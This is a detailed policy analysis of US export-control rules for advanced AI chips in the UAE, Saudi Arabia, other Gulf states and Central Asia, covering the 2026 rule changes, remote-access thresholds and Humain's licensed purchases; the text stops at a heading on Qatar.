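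The small-purchase exception of 2025 excluded dealers, but this exemption lets them take part in some sales. It depends on the ultimate consignee and the end users, so an unlisted firm can act as purchaser or intermediary if the servers go on to a listed recipient. A dealer who wants to keep servers in stock for future customers needs a licence, because the dealer is the final recipient for the time being.

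The exemption covers only chips going to the UAE or changing hands there between listed recipients. G42 would need separate permission to move servers from Abu Dhabi to a data centre in Kazakhstan, and a licence to sell old ones to an unlisted firm in Sharjah.

The third step of the test matters most for Chinese customers. A Chinese company's Dubai branch still needs a licence under the May guidance from BIS (2026), unless one of a few licence exceptions is available. Exporters also cannot ignore signs that a listed recipient intends to pass the chips on. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars a company from dealing in goods if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowledge.

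### Why the US government favoured the UAE

BIS justified the July rule on grounds of defence, trade and investment. The United States had made the UAE a "Major Defense Partner" in September 2024, a status that only India then shared. That status alone relaxed no export controls, and the July rule was the first to attach significant benefits to it. BIS also cited the two countries' decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's "key role" during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran in 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance to Washington's Iran strategy and to new revenue for American technology companies.

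The war probably explains the timing better than the AI agreement does. The agreement was already more than a year old, and much of the rule concerns drones, satellites and military equipment unrelated to data centres. But defence cooperation cannot explain why BIS approved Apple and Meta or gave G42 a deadline to become American, decisions that make sense only as AI policy.

BIS also described the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a source of over $1 trillion in foreign direct investment in the United States. That figure must include pledges or other holdings, because Japan was the largest direct investor in US government statistics for 2024, with about $800 billion.

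The rule could also help the UAE government when it invests in American companies, according to Morgan Lewis. Investors must give advance notice of some deals involving sensitive technology to a US government committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. A foreign investor can avoid certain mandatory filings if it would be eligible to receive that technology under STA. G42 and Core42 do not benefit, because BIS did not approve them for STA.

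BIS estimated that exporters would file about 50 fewer licence applications a year and save $950 in total. These small figures are a poor guide to the effect on AI chips, because a single licence can cover tens of thousands of GPUs.

Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template if the United States gives other Gulf states comparable treatment, which it has not done so far. The November 2026 agreement with Qatar capped the number of chips, whereas the UAE's list has no cap.

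### Diversion, Chinese ties and the replies

The UAE is a major trading hub, so goods can easily pass through it to other countries. BIS acknowledged this danger in the rule, describing its work with Emirati authorities to stop illicit procurement networks from exploiting the country's new status and transport links. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country for this purpose. It also praised the UAE as a regional leader in export controls.

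Physical smuggling is probably the smaller risk under this arrangement. The list contains a few large, well-known recipients, and a rack weighs more than a tonne, so it would be hard to remove unnoticed. Small trading companies, which would make much better fronts for smugglers, still need a licence. Government agencies are the weak point, because BIS approved them all at once without naming them or, as far as the rule shows, checking how each one guards its equipment.

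Renting out computing power is the more serious problem. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an Italian newspaper analysis, reported critics' fear that the computing power G42 can now buy without limit might end up being rented to Beijing. G42 does want foreign customers. EconoTimes reported in October that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export industry for the UAE.

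When BIS published the rule, American law did little to restrict such rentals. According to Covington, BIS's policy was that exporters might need a licence if they knew that chips would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary commercial customer from China was not clearly covered. BIS closed much of this gap with its remote-access controls of November 2026. These controls are in Part 744, so they apply to G42 and Microsoft even though both are on the list.

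The objection was stronger because G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company. G42 replied that it was removing Chinese hardware and had sold its Chinese investments. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that included security commitments to the US and UAE governments.

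*US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, publicly defended the July decision, calling some of the commentary inaccurate and arguing that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security. There is a reasonable case for this view, since a company whose whole business depends on American chips has a strong motive to obey American rules, and BIS can remove it from the list. The motive weakens once a company has enough chips for several years, which is an argument for short approvals like those of G42 and Core42 and against the open-ended ones.

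Other critics worried less about China than about the terms of the deal. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the administration had significantly relaxed its controls and that it was unclear what the United States had received in return. The rule does little to address this concern. The military help and most of the investment that BIS cited had happened or been promised before July, and BIS did not tie the new access to the matching data-centre investment agreed in 2025. G42's conversion into an American company would be a new concession, but its value depends on a definition that BIS has not published.

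Defenders can reply that governments often reward allies for past help, and that the UAE had accepted American terms in 2025 expecting to get chips. That is a fair defence of granting access, but it does not explain why BIS set no limit on quantity.

### The list since July

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) still listed the same names in a later copy dated 26 August 2026. That was too early to judge how open the list is, because a company that applied on the day of publication could have waited until mid-August for an answer, and BIS would then still have had to amend the regulations.

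The November 2026 rule made it unclear whether UAE buyers who are not on the list still need a licence. It abolished the worldwide licence requirement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had relied on in July to keep control of the most powerful chips going to the UAE. The older requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries no longer covers the UAE, which has left D:4. Unlisted Emirati buyers should still assume that they need a licence, because BIS presented the November requirements as additions to the existing ones and did not announce any relaxation for the UAE in its summary of the rule. It seems unlikely that BIS would accidentally exempt every unlisted Emirati company in a rule meant to stop diversion, but an exporter with a large order should check the amended section 742.6 before relying on either reading.

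## The rules in force since November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced new controls. Most buyers in the Gulf and all buyers in Central Asia again need an individual licence for data-centre chips, as they did in 2023. The main change for data-centre operators in both regions is that they now need American permission to rent more than a few hundred GPUs to Chinese or Russian companies.

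### Eighteen months without enforcement

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the text of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) unchanged, so the worldwide licence requirement remained in section 742.6. A company in Mumbai could ignore the requirement, because it was introduced only in January 2025 and BIS had promised not to apply it.

Since 2023, companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed (D:5) country or Macau had needed a licence wherever they were located. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement was originally in section 744.23. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into section 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide requirement. Some exporters therefore wondered whether BIS had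 suspended the older requirement along with the worldwide one.

BIS answered more than a year later, in guidance dated 31 May 2026. It told exporters to keep applying for licences for these companies unless one of a few licence exceptions was available. It allowed genuine data-centre operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to continue using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". The guidance did not excuse past violations, and Crowell & Moring advised companies with doubts about earlier shipments to consider disclosing them voluntarily.

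The guidance did not fully settle whether a Saudi or Kazakh buyer with no Chinese parent needed a licence. Crowell & Moring described the non-enforcement policy as covering destination-based controls on transactions that did not involve companies from D:5 or Macau. On a literal reading of that description, a Saudi-owned company in Riyadh could have bought GPUs without a licence. Morrison Foerster, however, read the guidance as keeping the licence requirement for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6.

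Morrison Foerster's reading is more convincing. The licence requirement for the Gulf and Central Asia predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Commerce Department was still authorising sales to individual Gulf companies in November 2025. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) also described only destinations outside D:1, D:4 and D:5 as generally free of the requirement. A supplier who shipped H100s to Riyadh or Almaty without a licence during those eighteen months would have had a weak defence.

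### What BIS removed

The November rule is an "interim final rule", so it took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. BIS gave some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules, according to Morrison Foerster.

An investment newsletter, Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the deletions section by section. The main ones are:

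- the worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips
- the three tiers and the national allocations
- the licence exceptions for small purchases and for buyers in favoured countries
- the framework for approved data-centre operators
- the export controls on the weights of unpublished AI models

For the Gulf and Central Asia, the deletions removed ceilings that BIS had never applied. A Saudi company no longer faces a national cap of 50,000 H100s, even in theory. It can also train a very large unpublished model without a separate licence for the weights, although BIS can still attach conditions to the licence for the chips.

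The loss of the operator framework may matter more. Gayed describes the whole data-centre framework as gone from section 748.15, which suggests that BIS did not restore even the October 2024 version, which predated the AI Diffusion Rule. If so, an operator in Doha or Astana can no longer qualify once and receive repeated shipments under that approval. The UAE's list of named recipients would be the only arrangement of that kind left in either region.

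### What BIS kept or restored

The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the older licence requirement for the most powerful chips with a worldwide one. Deleting only the worldwide requirement would have left no destination-based requirement for H100s going to Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan so, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS also restored the earlier requirements for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

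It also kept the January 2025 rule's worldwide scope for the foreign direct product rule and its licence exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing. A private server assembler in Dammam or Almaty should therefore still be able to use that exception.

The two exceptions from 2023 probably also remain in force, since neither is among the deletions Gayed lists. If so, a shop in Almaty can still import gaming cards under Advanced Computing Authorized.

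The list of approved recipients in the UAE, Supplement No. 8, also appears to be unaffected. BIS created it in July 2026, so it was not part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announced no change to it in November.

It is less certain how BIS will review applications from Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and their neighbours. Since 2023 it had normally reviewed them with a presumption of approval. That presumption probably still applies, because BIS announced no stricter policy in its summary of the November rule and presented the new requirements as additions to the existing ones. An applicant should still confirm this in the amended section 742.6(b) before relying on it in a contract.

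The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", in line with the presidential order on official language (Executive Order 14434). "Advanced SI semiconductors" are the same chips as before, and the controls apply whether or not the buyer is building a superintelligent system.

### Who needs a licence now

The table covers data-centre chips such as the B200. The middle column describes what BIS appears to have required in practice during the non-enforcement period, regardless of the text of the EAR.

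| Buyer | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local company or ministry in Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman | Licence | Licence |
| Local company or ministry in Central Asia | Licence | Licence |
| Named recipient in the UAE | Licence until July 2026, then none | None |
| Other company in the UAE | Licence | Probably a licence |
| American company's subsidiary in Riyadh or Almaty | Licence | Licence |
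| Indian company in Mumbai | None | None |
| Local company in Singapore | None | Licence |
| American company's subsidiary in Singapore | None | None, but the supplier must report |
| Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere | Licence | Licence |

Companies in Singapore lost more than anyone in the Gulf or Central Asia. The new data-centre control applies in addition to these requirements, so even a seller to Mumbai may need a licence if the chips will serve Chinese customers.

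### The five added countries

The new destination requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Recipients in the five countries do not need a licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster note that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips has to report these transactions. According to Gayed, the reports are monthly and the first cycle began on 1 December 2026. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a BIS licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

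Gulf investors are in the less favoured group. If a Saudi or Qatari company builds a data centre in Brazil or Malaysia, it now needs a licence there as well as at home. Before November, it could have avoided the wait for a licence by building in those countries.

The exclusion could also give G42, the Emirati AI group, more reason to become a U.S. company. BIS has not defined "U.S. company" for the UAE's list, but the test for the five countries is where a company is headquartered. If G42 actually moved its head office to the United States, it could probably receive chips in Singapore or Brazil without a licence, whatever happened to its approval in the UAE.

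Gayed calls the rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy and welcomes the advantage it gives American companies. The reversal is large when measured against the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, because BIS has freed most of the world from that text's licensing requirements. But BIS removed hardly any of the controls it was enforcing in October 2026, and it added five countries and a new control on data centres.

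### American companies in Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan

An American company building in Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan has no equivalent relief. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the exclusion to "these five countries", and the restored licence requirement for Country Groups D:1 and D:4 applies regardless of who owns the data centre. Amazon would need a licence to install B200s in Riyadh, as would Oracle in Almaty.

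BIS considers Malaysia risky enough to need a new control, yet an American cloud company can fill a data centre there more easily than in Kuwait, a close military partner of the United States for decades. In the UAE, eight American companies have even better terms, because BIS does not require monthly reports under Supplement No. 8.

The difference probably comes from the order in which BIS wrote the rules. Before November, American cloud companies could expand in Singapore and Malaysia without licences, and the exclusion let them continue. They had needed licences in Saudi Arabia since 2023, so keeping that requirement imposed no new restriction on them. BIS may also want to keep licences as a bargaining tool in the Gulf, where Washington has been negotiating chip sales country by country. That explanation is weaker for Kazakhstan, and American companies there could make a reasonable case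 to BIS during the comment period for extending the exclusion.

Until BIS does so, these companies have to apply for individual licences and wait for a decision. They can expect at least as favourable a review as local buyers, and in Qatar the November agreement reserves up to 200,000 chips for data centres that American companies run.

### Why renting was legal before

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could often rent one abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

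BIS has not abandoned that position entirely. The new section 744.24 controls the chips behind the service. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know two things:

1. A data centre will use the chips.
2. The data centre will provide more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

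The data centre can be in any country, including the United Kingdom and Japan. BIS reviews applications case by case. A Saudi operator that wanted new chips partly for a large Chinese customer would therefore probably lose the more favourable treatment that Saudi buyers normally get.

The control also covers chips that are already installed. Under the EAR, a change in who uses an item or how they use it can count as a transfer within the country. An operator in Kuwait might buy GPUs for local banks and rent them to a Chinese company two years later. If the service exceeded the threshold, the operator would need a licence even though no hardware had moved.

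Morrison Foerster point out that a server maker cannot avoid the requirement by building American chips into a mostly foreign machine. For many other goods, American content below a certain share of the value does not trigger the EAR's controls, but BIS set no such threshold here.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

| GPU | TPP each | Most GPUs within the threshold | Whole servers or racks |
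|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 servers (752 GPUs) |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 servers (328 GPUs) |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks (288 GPUs) |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2 racks (144 GPUs) |

This is less than half of what one buyer could have received in a year under the small-purchase exception of 2025. But 333 B200s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed could still train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in about eight months. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the 2025 rule's cutoff for the most advanced models, would take them more than ten years. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese company from renting a leading training cluster at one site, but still allows it to train smaller models and run finished ones.

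TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental does not affect the calculation. A customer that rents 400 B200s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 300 all year does not, even though the second gets well over a hundred times as much computing. BIS could fix this by counting GPU-hours, but operators would then have to track every customer's use over time.

### A Chinese customer in Riyadh

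Suppose a Saudi operator has 4,000 B200s in Riyadh, all bought under BIS licences. A Chinese carmaker asks to rent 320 of them to run a driving assistant. Those chips total 11.52 million TPP, so section 744.24 does not require a licence. The operator must still check its existing licences, because BIS may have made them conditional on excluding Chinese customers.

If the carmaker then wants another 20 GPUs, the total rises to 12.24 million TPP and the operator needs a licence for the expanded service. The operator would probably refuse the request, because an application could take months and would give BIS a reason to examine its whole customer list.

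The outcome is less clear if the operator stays at 320 GPUs for the carmaker and rents 100 to a Chinese games company. Each customer is below the threshold of 12 million TPP, but together they use 15.12 million. Wiley describe the threshold as applying to computing power provided to "an entity", which might give each customer a separate threshold. Morrison Foerster describe it as an aggregate for companies from D:5 and Macau, which suggests one total. A cautious operator should count the two customers together, because separate thresholds would let a data centre devote all 4,000 GPUs to a dozen or so Chinese companies, which would defeat the purpose of the control.

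Resellers make the count harder. The operator might rent 500 GPUs to a Dubai cloud company that serves Chinese start-ups. Because BIS included indirect access, the operator must look beyond the Dubai company. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including checks on direct and indirect ownership.

### A Russian customer in Kazakhstan

Suppose a Kazakh operator has data centres in Almaty and Astana, and the local subsidiary of a Russian technology company wants to rent three GB300 racks. The subsidiary is a Kazakh company with Kazakh staff, but its ultimate parent is in Moscow, and Russia is in Country Group D:5. The three racks total 12.96 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence if they are all in Almaty.

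Splitting the order does not necessarily help. With two racks in Almaty and one in Astana, each site would be below the threshold, but BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities connected by a network to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Most cloud companies connect their sites this way. To stay below the threshold, the Kazakh operator would have to run the Astana rack as a separate system, and then the Russian customer could not easily use all three racks for one training run.

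Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computers that serve customers from D:5 countries or Macau separate from their other computers. For a small Kazakh company with a Russian customer, this might cost more than the contract is worth.

Even below 12 million TPP, the Russian deal could violate separate US sanctions on many Russian companies and banks, which can apply to a single GPU. The operator also could not hand over a rack for the Russian company to control in its own building, because transferring the hardware to a company from a D:5 country requires a licence at any quantity unless an exception applies. In practice, the new threshold matters more for Chinese customers than for Russian ones.

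### Existing contracts and the February deadline

Some data centres were providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 or Macau before the rule appeared. BIS gave them 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence to continue. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to Gayed, and operators that miss it "face future export restrictions".

The operator must have the licence by the deadline, but an ordinary review can take 90 days or more, so even a company that applied on the first day could be late. Reducing a Chinese customer to 41 B200 servers would be quicker than getting a licence.

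BIS also did not specify what restrictions it was threatening or how long they would last. For a Gulf operator that plans to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, even a short interruption in supplies could cost more than all its Chinese customers bring in. Many operators will therefore probably end or shrink their contracts with Chinese customers.

Lawyers may challenge how BIS treats earlier services. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of past deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that rented GPUs to a Chinese company in 2025 could cite BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014. This is a good argument about past rentals, but it would not protect the operator from refusals when it next applied for chips.

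### The exemption for recommender systems

The new licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose which products or videos to show. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent 1,000 B200s in Riyadh to recommend clothes to Saudi shoppers without triggering section 744.24.

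The exemption protects a real business, since Chinese shopping and video apps have many users in the Gulf and need computers near them. But the GPUs that rank videos can also train language models. An operator would need to know what its customer was running, but cloud customers usually keep their software and data private. Technical monitoring and a contract that limits the customer to recommendations would help, but neither would reliably expose a customer that ran other jobs at night.

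The exemption removes only the licence requirement for remote access. The Saudi operator would still need a licence to import the GPUs, and the Chinese retailer would still need one to own them.

### Consequences for governments

In the rule, BIS said it plans to monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the American export control system. It could also put individual foreign companies on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, or temporarily ban exports to them.

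The UAE has the most to lose from a downgrade. It joined A:5 only in July 2026, and BIS could return it to the less favoured groups with another amendment. Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan are not in A:5, but BIS could replace their presumption of approval with case-by-case review or refuse particular projects. Import restrictions would be a more serious threat to countries that sell metals, fertiliser or oil to the United States, though imposing them over rented GPUs would be drastic.

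BIS did not define tolerance, so a government cannot tell how much it must do. Kazakhstan has no obvious way to know which foreign companies rent computing power in Almaty unless it makes operators report them. The vagueness may be deliberate, since it encourages governments to do more than a fixed standard would require. It also leaves them exposed to changes in US officials' attitudes.

BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an arrangement that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen before, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This also makes it harder to get clarification, because exporters normally take their questions to BIS, whose officials now have to interpret a text that others drafted.

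## Individual licences for Saudi Arabia and the smaller Gulf states

Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are in Country Group D:4, so suppliers need an individual licence to send them data-centre chips. The best-documented buyer is Humain, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Six months later, the US Commerce Department approved exports to Humain of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s. In September 2026, Humain's NVIDIA cloud was running on 1.1 megawatts, enough for fewer than 500 GPUs. Humain also had an AMD system that was probably much larger, but it has not published that system's size.

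### How an application works

The supplier, rather than the Gulf buyer, normally applies for the licence. If the chips ship from the United States, the applicant is the exporter, such as NVIDIA or the server maker Dell. If they ship from Taiwan, the foreign company shipping them can apply instead. The applicant tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the type, quantity and price of the products. It also names the purchaser, any intermediaries, the final recipient and the end users, and describes how they will use the chips. Humain rents out computing power, so officials will probably want to know about its customers too.

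The review then follows these steps:

1. Within nine days, BIS checks the application and normally refers it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.
2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. BIS treats silence as no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to more senior officials, then to cabinet members and finally to the president.
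4. If the application succeeds, BIS issues the applicant a licence that sets out the products, quantity, recipients and conditions.

The supplier holds the licence and must tell the buyer about any conditions that apply to the buyer. Four departments review licence applications, but only Commerce investigates violations, as GAO notes. Commerce can fine companies or blacklist them, though a company like Humain, which needs new chips every year, may worry more about its next application.

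US law generally keeps licences and applications for them confidential. Outsiders usually learn of a licence or application only if the government or a company announces it, so a country with no publicly known licence may still have received chips.

### The usual conditions

BIS can attach whatever conditions the departments agree on. For a large data centre, it has reason to cover four subjects:

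- *Security.* The operator protects the building and its networks, and keeps the chips at an agreed site.
- *Reporting.* It accounts for the chips, and US officials can inspect them.
- *Chinese suppliers and customers.* It limits Chinese equipment near the chips and checks who rents them.
- *Government assurances.* The host government promises to prevent diversion and to help if something goes wrong.

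The exact terms for Humain are secret. The Commerce Department's undated *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions only "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and BIS monitoring of compliance. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that Bloomberg's sources would not describe the security conditions. investingLive's *U.S. to approve major AI-chip sales to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, refers to strict safeguards against China and reports that some officials had earlier resisted sending such chips directly to state-linked companies.

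Their concern had some basis. Fortune (2025) noted that Saudi Arabia has defence technology agreements with China and that the oil company Aramco has spoken openly about using Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek. Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain, and the Public Investment Fund owns the rest. Running a downloaded DeepSeek model in Riyadh does not give a Chinese company access to the chips, so it is weak evidence of diversion. It would be more serious if Chinese engineers worked on the servers or Chinese customers rented them.

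Soliman argued in a January 2026 policy memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, that codifying the standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. Publishing them would also help companies in countries such as Kuwait and Oman, which cannot design a data centre to meet Humain's conditions without knowing what they are.

### What Humain said it would buy

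Humain has announced far more computing power than Commerce is publicly known to have approved. In May 2025, NVIDIA described a plan for up to 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. In November, Humain raised the plan to as many as 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs over three years, but it also added sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Chips for the US sites do not need an export licence, and Humain has not published how many GPUs will go to each country.

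Elon Musk's xAI plans to join Humain in building a Saudi data centre of more than 500 megawatts. The two companies intend to launch the first 18,000 GB300s together, according to the company release *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, so the May plan already includes those chips. Humain also has an agreement with Amazon that covers NVIDIA systems and Amazon's own AI chips. Under it, they plan to develop Arabic language models and a marketplace of AI agents for government services, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025).

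AMD is Humain's second large supplier. Fortune put their deal at $10 billion for 500 megawatts over five years. In November 2025, AMD (2025) announced a joint venture with Humain and the network-equipment maker Cisco that would install up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, starting with 100 megawatts. Humain also aims for 200 megawatts of Qualcomm systems, starting in 2026, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm.

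Using several suppliers makes Humain less dependent on NVIDIA, but not on Washington. BIS applies the same performance thresholds to every American chip maker.

### The November 2025 approvals

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42, the Emirati AI group, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The department did not say whether it had issued one authorisation per company or several licences to their suppliers, or how it would convert other chips into GB300 equivalents.

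If the limit is measured in total processing performance (TPP), each company can receive 2.1 billion TPP. That is equivalent to about 133,000 H100s and is 2.7 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to all of Saudi Arabia for three years. It is still a small part of what Humain plans to buy. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain announced its 600,000-GPU plan only hours before the approval. Even if half of those GPUs went to American sites, Humain would need more than eight times the approved number for Saudi Arabia.

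Commerce promised to keep supporting exports to both countries, so the 35,000 chips were probably meant as a first instalment. Approving chips in stages lets Washington check how Humain handles the first ones before it allows more. But Humain has to plan buildings and sign up customers before it knows whether it will have enough chips.

Since July 2026, G42 has been able to buy chips without a licence or a limit, an arrangement that lasts until at least April 2027, while Humain still depends on individual approvals.

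### What was running by autumn 2026

Humain has moved more slowly than it planned. It intended to open 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in both Riyadh and Dammam, 100 in each city, in early 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. Its NVIDIA cloud launched on 1 September with 1.1 megawatts, more than 90% of it in use, according to Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce was already using the service for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

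Humain did not publish the number of GPUs, but its later plan for similar B300 servers allows about 2.3 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 1.1 megawatts supports about 470 B300s, or 25 million TPP. A single buyer could have received that many in a year under the 2025 small-purchase exception, if the exception had been usable for Saudi Arabia.

The AMD system is more substantial. AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that its MI355X GPUs were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". Its chief executive, Lisa Su, called the site AMD's largest cluster outside the United States for running finished models, according to Middle East AI News. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026, which is a target for the year, not the number already running. AMD rates the MI355X at about 10 petaFLOPS for 6-bit arithmetic, which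 gives it a TPP of about 60,000, the same as a GB300. Thirteen thousand of them would almost match Saudi Arabia's entire three-year allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule.

Humain also has Qualcomm systems in place, and Adobe is moving some of its work onto them, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026).

The table separates what companies have announced from what is known to be licensed, delivered and operating. "Not published" does not mean zero.

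| Project | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's NVIDIA chips as a whole | Up to 600,000 over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the US | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Not published | 1.1 MW, or about 470 B300s (September 2026) |
| First cluster with xAI (part of the total above) | About 18,000 GB300s | No separate licence public | Not published | No public report |
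| Expansion of October 2026 | About 27,000 NVIDIA GPUs | No separate licence public | Not published | First phase due to begin in late 2026 |
| AMD joint venture and cloud | 13,000 GPUs in 2026; up to 1 GW by 2030 | No separate licence public | Not published | Live since August 2026; number not published |
| Qualcomm systems | 200 MW, starting in 2026 | No separate licence public | Not published | Some in place; number not published |

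Commerce may have counted the AMD chips towards the 35,000, because it approved an "equivalent" rather than a particular brand, or AMD could have obtained a separate licence. The chips are far above the control threshold, so they should not have reached Saudi Arabia without US authorisation.

### The 84-megawatt expansion

In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of additional NVIDIA capacity. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the breakdown, citing the Emirati newspaper The National:

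| Phase | Power | GPUs | User | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 14 MW | About 6,000 | Not stated | Starting in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Vera Rubin, first project | 50 MW | About 15,000 | Unnamed US customer | June 2027 |
| Vera Rubin, second project | 20 MW | About 6,000 | Humain's cloud | July or August 2027 |

Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's next chip generation after Blackwell. The source gives a combined total of 21,000 GPUs for the two Rubin projects, which the table divides in proportion to each project's power. Both projects still depended on final agreements when Humain announced them.

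Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts were part of its earlier targets, but some of them probably were. In September it had planned to expand its cloud from 1.1 to 35.1 megawatts by 2027, and adding the 14-megawatt and 20-megawatt projects to the existing 1.1 gives exactly that total. The main new element in October therefore seems to be the American customer.

Whether Humain needs more licences depends on who owns the chips and how Commerce counts them. NVIDIA rates a Rubin GPU's 4-bit speed at 35 petaFLOPS for training and 50 for running models. If Commerce used the lower figure, a Rubin would have a TPP of 140,000, equal to 2.3 GB300s. Humain's own 6,000 Rubins, the 6,000 B300s, the existing cloud and 13,000 AMD chips would then come to about 33,000 GB300 equivalents, just within the approved amount. With the higher figure, the total would be about 39,000, and Humain would need permission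 for more.

The American customer's 15,000 Rubins would add at least 35,000 GB300 equivalents. Humain's approval would not cover them along with everything else, so somebody will probably need a new licence. This would be true even if an American company owned the chips, since BIS gives US companies no exemption in Saudi Arabia. But a well-known American tenant should make approval easier, because officials would have less reason to fear that a Chinese company would end up with the computing power.

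### Whether Saudi Arabia can get the UAE's terms

There is no public evidence that Saudi Arabia has asked for a list of licence-free recipients like the UAE's, or that Washington has offered one, though the two governments may have discussed it privately. In July 2026 BIS changed the rules only for the UAE, and Saudi Arabia remains in D:3 and D:4.

Saudi Arabia has some of the same political advantages. It signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, and President Trump announced that he would make the kingdom a major non-NATO ally. But Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain already had that status, and BIS kept all three in D:4.

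Saudi Arabia's defence technology ties with China could be an obstacle to removing it from D:4, particularly because D:4 concerns missiles. BIS could instead leave Saudi Arabia in D:4 and create a separate list of companies for AI chips alone. Humain would be an obvious candidate, as would the American companies already on the UAE's list.

The US government has little reason to hurry to exempt Humain from individual licences. It can attach new conditions each time the company needs more chips, and an exemption would remove much of that influence.

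### Qatar

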